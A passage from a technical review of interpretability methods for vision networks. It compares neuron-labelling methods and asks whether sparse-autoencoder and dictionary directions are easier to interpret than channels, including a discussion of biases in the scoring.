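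When people write their own descriptions, agreement also depends on how a program compares the wording. "Sneakers" and "running shoes" count as complete disagreement if the program requires the same words, but a sentence encoder will treat them as nearly the same. An encoder may also give "dog" and "poodle" a high similarity, although the two labels predict very different activations. MILAN's score of 0.362 for similarity to human descriptions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar two people's descriptions of the same unit are on that scale. The agreement scores from Colin and colleagues' free-text test can't provide that comparison, because they use a different scale and cover different units. *Beyond Top Activations* avoids comparing wording, because its raters judge labels against images.

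### Agreement on whether a unit has a good label

The evidence here is much more limited. In the 2017 study, workers accepted a human phrase for about 76 per cent of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 59 per cent in its first. These figures come from one old network. They also cover only strongly activating regions, so a channel could pass even if its moderate responses were unrelated to the phrase.

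The scores in *Beyond Top Activations* can show that a unit has a good label but not that it lacks one, because the labels tested may all have been bad. For one ResNet-50 channel, the best of the five labels was MAIA's "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", so a study without MAIA would have underestimated how well that channel can be labeled.

Machine cutoffs don't reliably show which units lack a good label either. Many of the labels that CLIP-Dissect's cutoff discards are partly or wholly right, so some of those units may have a usable label. A better test would ask several people to describe each unit or say that they can't, and then check whether they agree on which units they can't describe. Researchers could then compare these answers with a machine score for whether a unit has a good label.

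### Agreement on which method is best

The main study compared five labelling methods on 100 random channels from the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 neurons from a late layer of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The researchers chose these methods because they did best in an automated test with SigLIP. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers limited each method to one concept or description per unit, so the linear explanations described earlier could not use their usual weighted sums.

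The table shows the average correlations. "SigLIP" is the automated test, "People" uses the raters' answers with π = 0.05, and "Both" uses the same answers with SigLIP's estimates as the starting probabilities:

| Method | ResNet-50: SigLIP | People | Both | ViT: SigLIP | People | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation | 0.241 | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.297 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.185 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
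| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.134 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.105 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.150 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear explanations rank first in every column, probably because only this method fits the whole activation range. The rest of the order is less certain. On the transformer, combining human judgments with SigLIP gives the same ranking of the five methods as SigLIP alone. With π = 0.05, however, MAIA drops from third to last, so the agreement between the human and machine rankings comes partly from using SigLIP in both.

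SigLIP was also used to generate the linear explanations. Their lead over CLIP-Dissect on the transformer is 0.088 with SigLIP's estimates included but only 0.008 without them. With π = 0.05, the lead isn't statistically significant on either network. Replacing SigLIP's estimates with those of its successor, SigLIP 2, gives the same ranking, but the two models are closely related and may share errors.

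Linear explanations also rank first on both networks under a simple majority vote, where SigLIP influences only the choice of images. In a further test without raters, the researchers used the labels to find ResNet-50 channels that could recognise classes the network had never been trained on. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the chosen channels had an average AUC of 0.787 with linear explanations, 0.763 with CLIP-Dissect and 0.697 with Describe-and-Dissect. For classes of places, linear explanations and CLIP-Dissect tied at 0.73. These results suggest that linear explanations are at least as good as CLIP-Dissect, but it is unclear how much better they are.

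Describe-and-Dissect does much worse in *Beyond Top Activations* than in its own study, where raters clearly preferred it to CLIP-Dissect and the older methods. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that methods based on language models often write labels that are too specific because they look only at strongly activating images. It also found that the quality of these labels varies more from unit to unit. The two studies didn't test identical systems, since the language model in Describe-and-Dissect was replaced with a newer, open one, but earlier tests had suggested that this kind of replacement wouldn't hurt the method.

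The raters may also affect the ranking. The researchers warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over complex ones because they lack specialist knowledge. Most people can mark every dog in a set of photographs but not every Tibetan terrier, so a method that correctly gives a unit the narrower label will score lower because of the workers' mistakes. Expert raters would reduce this bias but cost more.

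Human raters may not be worth the money for many labels. In the validation test on ten channels, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label with a fixed π, and the main study collected only 540. The researchers recommend SigLIP alone for budgets below 100 ratings per label, SigLIP combined with human ratings for 100 to 1,000, and human ratings alone above 1,000. But the validation used ImageNet classes, which SigLIP performs well on. For a medical or abstract concept, it might take far fewer human ratings to exceed SigLIP's accuracy.

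### A scene classifier and three sources of labels

The ranking of labelling methods can also depend on what researchers count, as it did in one 2024 study. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, by Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, compares CLIP-Dissect with GPT-4 and with concept induction, a method based on formal logic. The study labelled the 64 units of a late layer in a ResNet-50V2 that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene.

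Concept induction compares images that activate a unit to at least 80 per cent of its maximum with images that activate it to at most 20 per cent. It searches a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia for one that covers objects in the first group but not in the second. Human annotations list the objects in each image. GPT-4 also received lists of objects as text, without the images.

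No raters judged the labels. For each label, the researchers collected photographs from Google Images and ran most of them through the network. They called a label confirmed if at least 80 per cent of its photographs activated the unit, however often other photographs did so too. For the label "cross walk", 89 per cent of the matching photographs activated the unit, as did 29 per cent of photographs for other labels. The researchers then used the remaining photographs to test whether each confirmed label's own images activated its unit more strongly than other images did:

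| Method | Units with a confirmed label | Units that also passed the second test | Different labels that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Dalal and colleagues rank concept induction first because it produced the most distinct labels. GPT-4 comes first if units are counted instead. Counting distinct labels makes sense for finding out how many concepts a layer represents, but several units may respond to the same thing, in which case repeated labels are correct. CLIP-Dissect comes last by both counts. It was also the only one of the three methods that didn't use the human annotations, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform against methods with the same information.

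Photographs retrieved with a label, like CoSy's generated images, can't reveal that the label is too narrow. Search results are also imperfect. Most of the "cross walk" results that failed to activate the unit were computer-generated, and one showed a sign and the sky instead of the crossing.

### Other layers and SAE features

The ranking in *Beyond Top Activations* comes from late layers of two networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers think Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained to recognise places, because Broden's concepts suit those units better. They also think Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA might do better on SAE features, though the study didn't test any. If these features are less polysemantic than channels, their top images should represent the whole activation range more accurately, so labels based on those images would miss less.

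## What the scores say about dictionary directions and channels

If dictionary directions are less polysemantic than channels, they should get higher interpretability scores. In the comparisons on convolutional networks described here, the directions score about as well as the channels or better, and the size of the advantage depends on the layer, the dictionary and the score. The directions also did better in a large human comparison, but those directions did not come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

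### Cluster centres and SAEs on a network for small photographs

Klindt and colleagues took the 256 channels at the end of the first block of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and looked for better directions in the same activation space. They used K-means clustering and a one-hidden-layer SAE, which they trained on the activations for 50,000 training images with several dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. They also tried three older ways of splitting activations into components: principal component analysis, independent component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF).

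The Interpretability Index (II) measures how alike a unit's top five images are, and scores closer to zero are better. The K-means directions scored best, with an average of −0.0159, and the best SAE averaged −0.0188. Both beat the channels, but it's unclear by how much, because the paper shows the channels' scores only as a box plot and doesn't give their average.

Varying the number of clusters from 128 to 512 made no visible difference. With 256 clusters there are exactly as many directions as channels, so the advantage of K-means does not depend on a larger dictionary. The advantage also appeared whichever LPIPS layer the researchers used to compare images.

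To test whether the good directions come only from channels that are already clear, the researchers split the channels at the median II into a better and a worse half and ran K-means with 128 clusters on each half separately. The directions scored higher than the channels in both halves, and the two sets of directions scored about the same. This is what one would expect if the channels that are hard to interpret individually carry clean features mixed together.

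### Harder versions of the task

Klindt and colleagues also had a program do the matching task for channels and K-means directions at several levels of difficulty. They made the task harder by taking the reference and query images from a narrower range around the middle of a unit's activations, such as the 45th to the 55th percentile. The program compared images by average colour, LPIPS or class label.

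Accuracy fell for both directions and channels as the range narrowed, but it stayed higher for directions at every difficulty and with all three similarity measures. This matters because the II covers only the five strongest images, and a direction could look consistent in those but not in others.

The directions' lead over channels was largest for colour, smaller for LPIPS and smallest for class labels. Units in an early layer could plausibly detect colour, so this doesn't count against the directions. But the evidence is strongest for the simplest kind of resemblance, and it is little help in judging whether directions in later layers represent objects more cleanly than channels do.

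### Adding two channels together

The simplest direction that is not a channel is the sum of two channels. Klindt and colleagues standardised the activations of every pair *a* and *b* in the layer, added them and calculated what they call the synergy:

$$\mathrm{Synergy}(a,b)=\mathrm{II}(a+b)-\max[\mathrm{II}(a),\mathrm{II}(b)].$$

Positive synergy means the sum of two channels scores higher than the better of the two. Many pairs had negative synergy, as expected when mixing two unrelated detectors, but a good fraction had positive synergy. Channels with a high II had the least room to improve when added to another channel. Channels that tend to be active together had slightly higher synergy, though some uncorrelated pairs also gave very clear sums.

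The 256 channels form 32,640 pairs, and each score depends on five images, so some pairs must score well by luck. The overall pattern is more informative than the best examples, and it suggests that a direction can improve on a poor channel more easily than on a good one.

The researchers also suggested why some channels are easy to interpret to begin with. For some images, only one channel in a group stays active after the ReLU, so it has to represent those images alone. They expected channels that are often active alone to be easier to interpret. Consistent with this, channels whose activity followed that of the rest of the layer had lower scores.

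### The gap exists before training

When Klindt and colleagues repeated the matching task on an untrained version of the network, the K-means directions already scored higher than the channels. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check on a language model in 2023 and also found that directions in an untrained model can be easier to interpret than its neurons.

Training changed what the units respond to. Colour was the best predictor of unit responses in the untrained network, and class labels became more predictive after training. But a higher score for directions than for channels is not enough to show that the network learned those directions.

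Klindt and colleagues found the same advantage in brain recordings. One dataset recorded how 449 sites in the visual cortex of macaques responded to 1,379 images. Clusters of activity were easier to predict than single sites, and in human brain scans they were easier to predict than single voxels (small cubes of tissue). The researchers take this as a sign that brains may use superposition too. The advantage could also arise because clustering finds groups of similar images in almost any system that responds to pictures, including one with random weights.

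### Two layers under the Machine Interpretability Score

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues tested SAEs with their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which imitates the human matching task. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, covers one layer of GoogLeNet and one of ResNet-50, and the results differ between the two.

The researchers trained ordinary SAEs and Gated SAEs, which decide separately which directions to use and how strongly, on GoogLeNet's mixed4b_3x3 layer with several expansion factors and sparsity weights. At the same sparsity, Gated SAEs had better fidelity, meaning that the network kept more of its classification performance when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations. Both types had an MIS between about 0.90 and 0.92, which was not a clear improvement on the channels' average of 0.912. The SAEs did describe the layer more sparsely, using fewer directions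 on a typical input than the roughly 75 channels that are active.

For ResNet-50, the researchers deliberately chose a less interpretable layer, layer2_2_conv2. Its channels averaged 0.854, below the network's overall average of 0.874. They trained ordinary SAEs with ten times as many units as the layer and varied the weight of the sparsity penalty:

| L0 | Average MIS of the SAE | Gain over the channels |
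|---|---|---|
| 233 | 0.892 | 0.038 |
| 138 | 0.908 | 0.054 |
| 99 | 0.916 | 0.062 |
| 75 | 0.915 | 0.061 |
| 60 | 0.919 | 0.065 |
| 49 | 0.918 | 0.064 |
| 41 | 0.922 | 0.068 |
| 35 | 0.918 | 0.064 |

All eight SAEs score higher than the channels, so the result does not depend on picking the best one. Reducing L0 to about 100 gives most of the benefit from sparsity. Below that, the score hardly changes, and differences such as 0.922 against 0.918 are too small to justify choosing one SAE over another.

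The SAEs in the first two rows have L0s of 233 and 138, so they have more directions active at once than the layer has channels (128). They still score well above the channels, so sparsity alone can't explain the higher scores. The table also omits reconstruction fidelity, which is usually lower for sparser SAEs, so it is unclear how much of the layer's information the high-scoring directions retain.

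### Why the paper reports no systematic difference

The 2024 paper reports in its main text "no systematic difference" between a model's original layer and two SAE variants. This seems to conflict with a gain of 0.068 on ResNet-50.

The appendix resolves most of the conflict, because there the phrase refers to a comparison of ordinary SAEs with Gated SAEs on the GoogLeNet layer. According to a separate sentence, the SAEs do not yet offer a strong benefit over the original layer, given how high that layer already scores. The ResNet-50 experiment comes afterwards and tests only ordinary SAEs. The main text reduces the GoogLeNet results to one sentence and leaves out the exception.

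The best SAE scores were about 0.92 in both networks. GoogLeNet's channels already scored about that high, but ResNet-50's scored lower. SAEs may help mainly where channels score low, which would also fit the pattern in the pairs of channels, though two layers are not enough to establish this.

The MIS can exceed 0.92, since GoogLeNet's easiest channels average 0.99. The SAEs therefore had room to score higher than the layer, but they did not.

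One possible reason is that mixed4b_3x3 is only one branch of its layer. GoogLeNet, or InceptionV1, splits many layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton trained SAEs on all branches of a layer together and found that many features were spread across several branches. An SAE that receives a single branch can't fully recover such features. However, Gorton tested other layers, and nobody has shown that training on a single branch held back the SAEs on mixed4b_3x3.

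### People compare channels with directions

The scores above come from programs, but *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compares channels and dictionary directions using human participants. Its three experiments used ResNet-50 and VGG16, both trained on ImageNet. Of the 481 people recruited, 392 passed the checks. Each participant did 40 trials of the matching task with either channels or dictionary directions.

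The directions came from CRAFT, a method based on NMF. The researchers preferred it to an SAE because it is more stable and because activations after a ReLU are never negative. An SAE can learn directions with negative entries, which point to places that no activation vector can reach. NMF takes a table *A* of activations, with one row per input, and approximates it as a product of two tables without negative entries:

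$$(Z^\ast,D^\ast)=\arg\min_{Z\ge 0,\;D\ge 0}\lVert A-ZD^{\top}\rVert_F.$$

The columns of *D* are the directions, and *Z* contains the amount of each direction in each input.

The study fitted a separate dictionary of ten directions for each of 80 channels per network, rather than one dictionary for a whole layer. The researchers fitted each dictionary to the layer's activations on the 300 images that activated the channel most, then kept the direction that was most often the strongest on those images. They ranked a pool of 2,900 images by that direction to choose which ones to show participants. The comparison therefore used one direction for each channel.

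Participants might have done better on the directions even if those directions hardly mattered to the network. To check this, the researchers measured how strongly each unit influenced the network's output by multiplying the unit's value by the gradient of the class score. Directions and their matching channels did not differ significantly in influence in ResNet-50, while the directions had slightly more influence in VGG16.

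### Results of the three experiments

The first experiment used the standard task on ResNet-50. Channels scored 78.8 per cent and directions scored 83.5 per cent. The channel score was fairly close to the 83 per cent that the 2023 study found for a similar set of units.

The other two experiments dealt with choosing by elimination, the shortcut that Colin and colleagues later measured in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. To limit it, the researchers looked for weak images with the same ImageNet labels as the strong ones, or with labels from the same broader category. The table gives the share of correct answers, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

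| Network and weak images | Channels | Directions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50, matched | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% | 8.9 |
| VGG16, matched | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% | 4.4 |

All three differences are statistically significant. Matching the weak images nearly doubled the directions' lead on ResNet-50. The increase of 4.2 points has a standard error of about 1.5, so it is unlikely to be noise. Elimination therefore doesn't seem to explain why the directions did better. However, when the researchers looked through the trials, they judged that the control had only partly worked.

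This is the best evidence from human participants that directions in convolutional networks can be easier to understand than channels, but it addresses a narrower question than whether a whole dictionary is easier to understand than a layer's channels. If a channel responds to cars and cats, the procedure picks a direction for whichever is more common among the channel's top images and drops the other. That direction should be clearer than the channel because it covers only one part of the mixture. The study does not show how the other nine directions would have scored, or what the average over a complete dictionary would be. Colin and colleagues leave dictionaries fitted to full layer activations to future research.

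### Depth and the choice of network

Scores for dictionary directions rose with layer depth, with a correlation of 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For channels, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that dictionaries help more in deeper layers.

That conclusion needs a test of the difference between the correlations, but the paper reports only a separate test of each one. If we treat channels and directions as independent, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors for ResNet-50 and 1.0 for VGG16. The trend is plausible, since later layers represent more complex things, but these data don't establish it.

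The choice of unit also affected which network looked better. With channels, participants did about equally well on both. With directions, ResNet-50 led by 3.6 points. Colin and colleagues attribute this to more superposition in ResNet-50, which they measured by how far each direction *d* spreads over the *p* channels of its layer:

$$H(d)=\frac{\sqrt p-\lVert d\rVert_1/\lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt p-1}.$$

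*H* is 1 if the direction is a single channel and 0 if it has equal weight on all channels. It averaged 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer with 256 channels, a direction with equal weight on 100 channels would score 0.40, and one with equal weight on about 86 would score 0.45. By this measure, neither network's directions are close to single channels, and the difference between the networks is modest.

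ResNet-50 leads only when dictionary directions are scored. The MIS survey scored channels, and VGG16 had the higher average there, 0.893 against 0.874 for ResNet-50. Colin and colleagues say that ResNet-50's lead contradicts the survey, but both results can be right. A ranking of networks by their channels may not hold for their dictionary directions.

### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

Gorton's 2024 work on SAEs in the early layers of InceptionV1 gives examples of what a dictionary can find, but it doesn't score the interpretability of channels or directions and uses no human raters. Gorton calls it a very early report and expects the examples to reflect a general trend, but doesn't try to defend that claim systematically.

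The most careful evidence concerns curve detectors, channels that respond to curves at particular orientations. Earlier researchers had studied this family closely and found that some orientations had no channel. Gorton showed the network artificial curves with many orientations and radii and recorded the responses. Some SAE features matched the known curve channels, and others responded to the missing orientations. This method measures what the features respond to without relying on anyone's impression of a few photographs, but it covers only one family of features that researchers already knew to look for.

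In other examples, an SAE separates a mixed channel into parts. Earlier work had found a channel in the layer mixed3b that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE represented it mainly with three features, one for each orientation and one that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. In these, the third feature was weaker and the other two were stronger. This supports the idea that the channel was a mixture and shows that a dictionary's features depend on its training settings.

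Some of the channels were already fairly clear. One in mixed3b responds to boundaries with fur on one side, and the SAE appeared to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. The split improves precision, but a score based on matching images might barely reflect that.

A later study, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), also leaves automated scoring to future work and suggests it as a way to understand the network on a larger scale.

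### Evidence from transformers

Dictionary directions also score higher than individual neurons in results from vision transformers, but these results don't settle whether the same is true of convolutional networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues report an average monosemanticity score (MS) of 0.0135 for the neurons in CLIP's last layer and 0.19 for one SAE on that layer, using DINOv2 as the image encoder to compute the score.

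Part of this gap may exist because SAE directions rarely fire, while the MS is low for any unit that is somewhat active on most images. People in this study did evaluate SAE directions, but only by judging which of two sets of top images looked more alike.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, people did more demanding tests with SAE directions from six transformers, but the study did not include neurons for comparison. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes the evidence for the interpretability of SAE features as inconclusive. The studies it cites as showing an advantage over neurons are about language models and protein models, while other work has found SAE features to be unstable.

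Each comparison in the table below measures either how alike a unit's images are or how well someone can predict its response, so none of them tests whether a word or phrase fits dictionary directions better than channels.

| Study | Network and layer | Dictionary | Score | Channels or neurons | Directions | Did people rate the directions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klindt and colleagues | ResNet-50 (CIFAR-10), first block | K-means | II | Lower; average not printed | −0.0159 | No |
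| Klindt and colleagues | Same layer | SAE | II | Lower; average not printed | −0.0188 at best | No |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | GoogLeNet, mixed4b_3x3 | SAE and Gated SAE | MIS | 0.912 | About 0.90 to 0.92 | No |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | ResNet-50, layer2_2_conv2 | SAE, ten times as many units | MIS | 0.854 | 0.892 to 0.922 | No |
| Colin and colleagues (2024) | ResNet-50, 43 layers | NMF, one direction per channel | Human accuracy, matched weak images | 76.2% | 85.1% | Yes |
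| Colin and colleagues (2024) | VGG16, 11 layers | NMF, one direction per channel | Human accuracy, matched weak images | 77.1% | 81.5% | Yes |
| Gorton | InceptionV1, five early layers | SAE | None; examples and curve responses | – | – | No |
| Pach and colleagues | CLIP (transformer), last layer | SAE | MS with DINOv2 | 0.0135 | 0.19 | Yes, but only for how alike the top images look |

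## What can bias a comparison of directions with channels

Dictionary directions and channels can get different scores for reasons unrelated to how well people understand them. Some of these reasons come from the score itself, others from the choice of units and images. Nobody seems to have measured most of them for vision dictionaries, so we often infer them from how the methods work, and we mark where we do.

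### Weak images that are arbitrary ties

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) uses the 200 images that give a unit its lowest activations as well as the 200 that give it its highest. A channel read before its ReLU has a different activation for almost every image, so its 200 lowest images are well defined. If they share a pattern, such as plain backgrounds, that pattern can reveal which test images activate the channel weakly.

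A sparse direction usually has no definite set of least-activating images. The sparsest SAE that Zimmermann and colleagues trained on ResNet-50 had 1,280 directions, of which 35 were active on an average input. An average direction therefore had an activation of exactly zero on about 97 per cent of inputs. If each input is a whole image, about 1.25 million of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images tie for the lowest activation, and the program has to pick 200 of them.

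We infer that the bias can favour either channels or sparse directions, depending on how the program picks among tied images. A random pick gives a sparse direction a mixed set of weak images with no theme, so elimination hardly helps. This favours channels, which keep whatever help their own weak images give. A sort that leaves tied images in their original order would favour sparse directions. ImageNet's training photographs normally sit in one folder per class, and the first folder holds over a thousand pictures of tench, a freshwater fish. Every sparse direction would then have 200 of these pictures as its weak images, and their shared theme would make elimination easier.

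This effect could be large. With the similarities from the earlier invented examples, a direction whose strong images have nothing in common (0.25 to each other and to everything else) scores 0.58 if the weak images are miscellaneous (0.30 to each other) and 0.90 if they are all fish (0.60 to each other).

Zimmermann and colleagues describe how they build the trials but don't mention ties, and we know of no released code that settles the question for their SAEs. Ties are less of a problem if the program encodes each position of an image separately and then averages the results, because a single active position makes the image's average greater than zero.

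The human data fit the idea that elimination helps channels more. When Colin and colleagues replaced the standard weak images for ResNet-50 with ones from similar classes, people's accuracy fell by 2.6 points for channels and rose by 1.6 points for directions. Their directions came from matrix factorisation rather than an SAE, so the result is only indirect evidence about ties.

In 2026, Colin and colleagues tested people with uninformative strong images as a control. We know of no study that has measured the MIS this way. The control would need a change for sparse directions, because it takes its uninformative images from the middle of the activation ranking. If a direction is active on 3 per cent of images, those in the middle of the ranking are as inactive as those at the bottom. Both reference sets would then be arbitrary, and the baseline should be close to 50 per cent if the program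 breaks ties at random.

Researchers can isolate the effect of ties by subtracting a constant from a channel's activation for each image and setting negative results to zero, with the constant chosen so that the channel is active on 3 per cent of images. The channel's strongest images stay the same and keep their order, but its weakest images become tied. Any change in the MIS then comes from the ties alone. To avoid ties in the comparison itself, researchers can rank an SAE's images by the encoder's output before the ReLU.

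### Directions too rare for the task

Ties can also affect the strong images. For each unit, the MIS uses the 180 strongest images as references and the next 20 as queries. Suppose that a direction is active on only 150 images, all of lighthouses. The references are then mostly lighthouses, but none of the 20 "strong" queries activate the direction. They differ from the weak queries only by chance, so the direction should score about 0.5, however clear its meaning is.

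Judging from the procedure, a direction needs at least 200 active images, or 0.016 per cent of the training set, to have a complete set of valid trials. This requirement favours channels, which are rarely selective enough to fall short of it.

Using fewer trials would help, because with five trials instead of 20, a unit needs only 50 active images. Zimmermann and colleagues tested smaller numbers of trials on GoogLeNet and found that the score approaches its 20-trial value as trials are added. It does so more slowly when each added trial changes which images the other trials use, as happens in practice. The number of trials has to be the same for channels and directions, because fewer trials also mean more extreme images.

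### Units left out of the average

Suppose that a layer has 1,000 units, of which 800 score 0.93 and 200 score 0.55. The average is

$$\frac{800\times0.93+200\times0.55}{1000}=0.854.$$

If someone removes the 200 low-scoring units, the average rises to 0.93, although no unit has become easier to understand. The average before removal is the same as that of the ResNet-50 channels that Zimmermann and colleagues compared with SAEs. The removal adds 0.076 to the average, more than the 0.068 that their best SAE gained over the channels. We have no evidence that selection caused their result, but a gain of that size should be reported with a full account of which units were averaged.

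Researchers have more reason to exclude units from a dictionary than from a layer, because many SAEs contain dead directions, which never activate. Zimmermann and colleagues exclude any unit whose highest and lowest activations over the training set differ by less than $10^{-8}$, a rule that would also remove every dead direction. The rule excluded few of the networks' own units. It excluded none in 256 of the 835 networks, and more than 1 per cent in only 89. The paper doesn't report how many directions it excluded from the SAEs.

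Excluding dead directions is reasonable, since they have no behaviour to understand. Excluding rarely active ones is harder to defend. Dropping them hides a fault in the dictionary if they score badly because they are noise, but keeping them unfairly lowers the dictionary's score if the task had too few images that activate them.

Excluding directions that are active too often can also bias the comparison. Colin and colleagues (2026) excluded SAE directions active on more than 10 per cent of image patches, which removed between about 7 and 90 candidates per model. For this cutoff they cite work by Sun and colleagues, whose title calls such dense directions "features, not bugs". The exclusion applied to all six models, so it probably did little to bias a comparison between them. It would bias a comparison with channels more, because many channels are active on most images and would have to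 be kept.

A lower bound on the average score shows how much the exclusions could matter. If 8,000 of a dictionary's 10,000 directions remain after filtering and average 0.92, counting the other 2,000 at the chance level of 0.5 lowers the average to 0.836. If the directions still score higher than the channels, the filter can't explain their lead. If they don't, the conclusion depends on what the 2,000 excluded directions were.

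### Duplicates and splits in large dictionaries

Scores are averaged over units rather than concepts, so near-copies of a dictionary's best directions can raise its average. Suppose a layer represents 100 concepts, of which 50 score 0.95 and 50 score 0.75. A dictionary with one direction for each concept averages 0.85. A dictionary with nine nearly identical directions for each higher-scoring concept and one for each lower-scoring concept averages 0.93.

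Splitting has a similar effect, even though the resulting directions aren't exact copies. In a larger dictionary, a direction for dogs may give way to separate directions for poodles, terriers and other breeds. Poodles look more like each other than dogs do. If the average similarity among the strong images rises from 0.50 to 0.70, MIS in the earlier example rises from 0.87 to 0.96. The finer directions may describe the network more precisely, so splitting isn't necessarily an error. But the higher scores don't mean the original dog direction was hard to understand.

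Both effects should favour dictionaries over channels, and large dictionaries over small ones. Klindt and colleagues used as many clusters as channels, which limits the number of duplicates but doesn't rule them out.

For larger dictionaries, researchers can merge directions that point almost the same way and check whether the remaining ones share top images. They can also weight each direction by how much it contributes to the reconstruction, so that ten copies that split one direction's contribution count about as much as one. The diversity test from Issa and colleagues could serve the same purpose once results for it exist.

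### Scores near the ceiling

The sigmoid in the MIS compresses differences at the top of the scale. An increase of 0.10 in the similarity gap *D* raises a score of 0.87 to 0.92, but a score of 0.96 only to 0.98. The same increase therefore adds about three times as much to the score of the less interpretable unit.

The MIS compresses differences between high scores, so improvements look smaller in layers that already score well. This could explain part of the contrast between the SAE results on GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, but not all of it, since the GoogLeNet SAEs still had room to score higher. Reporting the average of *D* beside the MIS would show the differences without this compression and require no extra computation.

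### Scores from extreme activations only

The standard MIS also ignores a unit's responses between the two ends of its range, and we infer that this hides more of a channel's behaviour than of a direction's. If a direction is active on 3 per cent of the training set, or about 38,000 images, its 200 strongest images are about 0.5 per cent of those. For a channel that is active on every image, the 200 strongest are only 0.016 per cent. If a channel's responses are clear at its peak but confusing elsewhere, the score does not reflect the confusion.

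Less extreme queries, such as those from the 2nd and 98th percentiles in the repeated survey of networks, are an obvious remedy, but they would bias the comparison against sparse directions. A direction that is active on 1 per cent of images has zero activation at both percentiles, so neither query would be a correct answer. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't publish a test with less extreme queries for the SAEs.

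A better design takes queries from the same ranks for both kinds of unit, for instance around the 200th, 2,000th and 10,000th strongest image, and stops where the direction is no longer active. This compares the units on equally rare images. A second version can compare them at equally strong responses by taking queries at a fixed fraction of each unit's maximum activation, such as half.

Klindt and colleagues have the best existing evidence, because their K-means directions still scored higher than the channels when the program used images from the middle of the range. They tested only one early layer, and as far as we know, no one has run a comparable test for an SAE on a convolutional network.

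### Averaging over positions

Both kinds of unit produce a grid of values for each image, and the way a program turns the grid into one number can change the ranking of the images. The table shows the responses of one direction at four positions in two invented images:

| Image | Responses | Average, then ReLU | ReLU, then average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small wheel in one corner | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0.75 |
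| Faint texture everywhere | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The texture ranks higher if the program averages before applying the ReLU, and the wheel ranks higher if it applies the ReLU first. A comparison is therefore unfair if the SAE encodes each position before averaging while the program averages the channels' raw values. The difference could favour either side. Applying the ReLU first preserves small, sharp responses, which may be easier to understand, but a similarity model that compares whole photographs may rate two images as dissimilar if they share only a wheel.

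Another mismatch can occur if an SAE is trained on vectors from single positions and then applied to a vector averaged over a whole image. Its code for the average may be poor for reasons unrelated to the dictionary, which should favour channels in the comparison.

Klindt and colleagues averaged over positions before they looked for directions, so channels and clusters were treated the same way, but their method can find only directions that are visible in the averages. For an SAE trained on single positions, the fairest equivalent is to apply a ReLU to the channels as well at every position, then average both the channels and the SAE features over positions. Repeating the test with the maximum instead of the average would show whether the result depends on this choice.

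### Similarity models related to the network

A similarity model is built from one or more vision networks. The versions of LPIPS and DISTS that Zimmermann and colleagues tested use AlexNet and VGG16, and DreamSim's networks include some trained in the style of CLIP. If the network under study is one of these or a close relative, the score partly measures the network's agreement with itself or with a close relative.

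If the similarity model uses the same activations as the dictionary, we expect the comparison to favour dictionary directions, and clusters most of all. K-means groups images whose activation vectors are close. Two images within a distance *r* of a cluster's centre are at most 2*r* apart, so the similarity model must rate them as similar, even if people don't. A channel doesn't guarantee this, because two images can activate it equally and differ in every other channel.

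The rule for ranking images can affect the comparison, so it should be the same for clusters and channels. Klindt and colleagues define a direction's activation as a dot product, which is highest for images far out along the direction. In two of their appendix analyses, however, they rank images by closeness to a cluster's centre, which picks typical members of the cluster.

Their main result doesn't seem to depend on a shared network. The network under study was a ResNet-50, while the LPIPS layers came from AlexNet. The clusters also scored highest when the program compared images only by average colour, which involves no network. A comparison on VGG16 that used DISTS would be much more doubtful, because DISTS uses VGG16 features. A comparison needs at least two similarity models with different architectures and training data, and a small set of human similarity judgments would be a further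 safeguard.

### Untrained networks

An untrained network has random weights and no features learned from data, but its units can still get good scores. The ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues tracked through training had an average MIS above chance before its first update. This starting value was probably above 0.70, since the axis of their chart is labelled every 0.05 and the lowest label is 0.75. The units' top images suggested that they responded largely to colour.

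The comparison between directions and channels has the same problem, since clusters beat channels even in the untrained network that Klindt and colleagues tested. They connect this to earlier evidence that convolutional networks represent images usefully even without training. A random filter still responds to colour and contrast, and clustering groups images that have these in common.

Such results don't make the scores wrong. If the question is only which units people can predict more easily, an untrained network's clusters may really be the easier ones. To show that the dictionary has found what the network learned, however, researchers need to compare two gaps:

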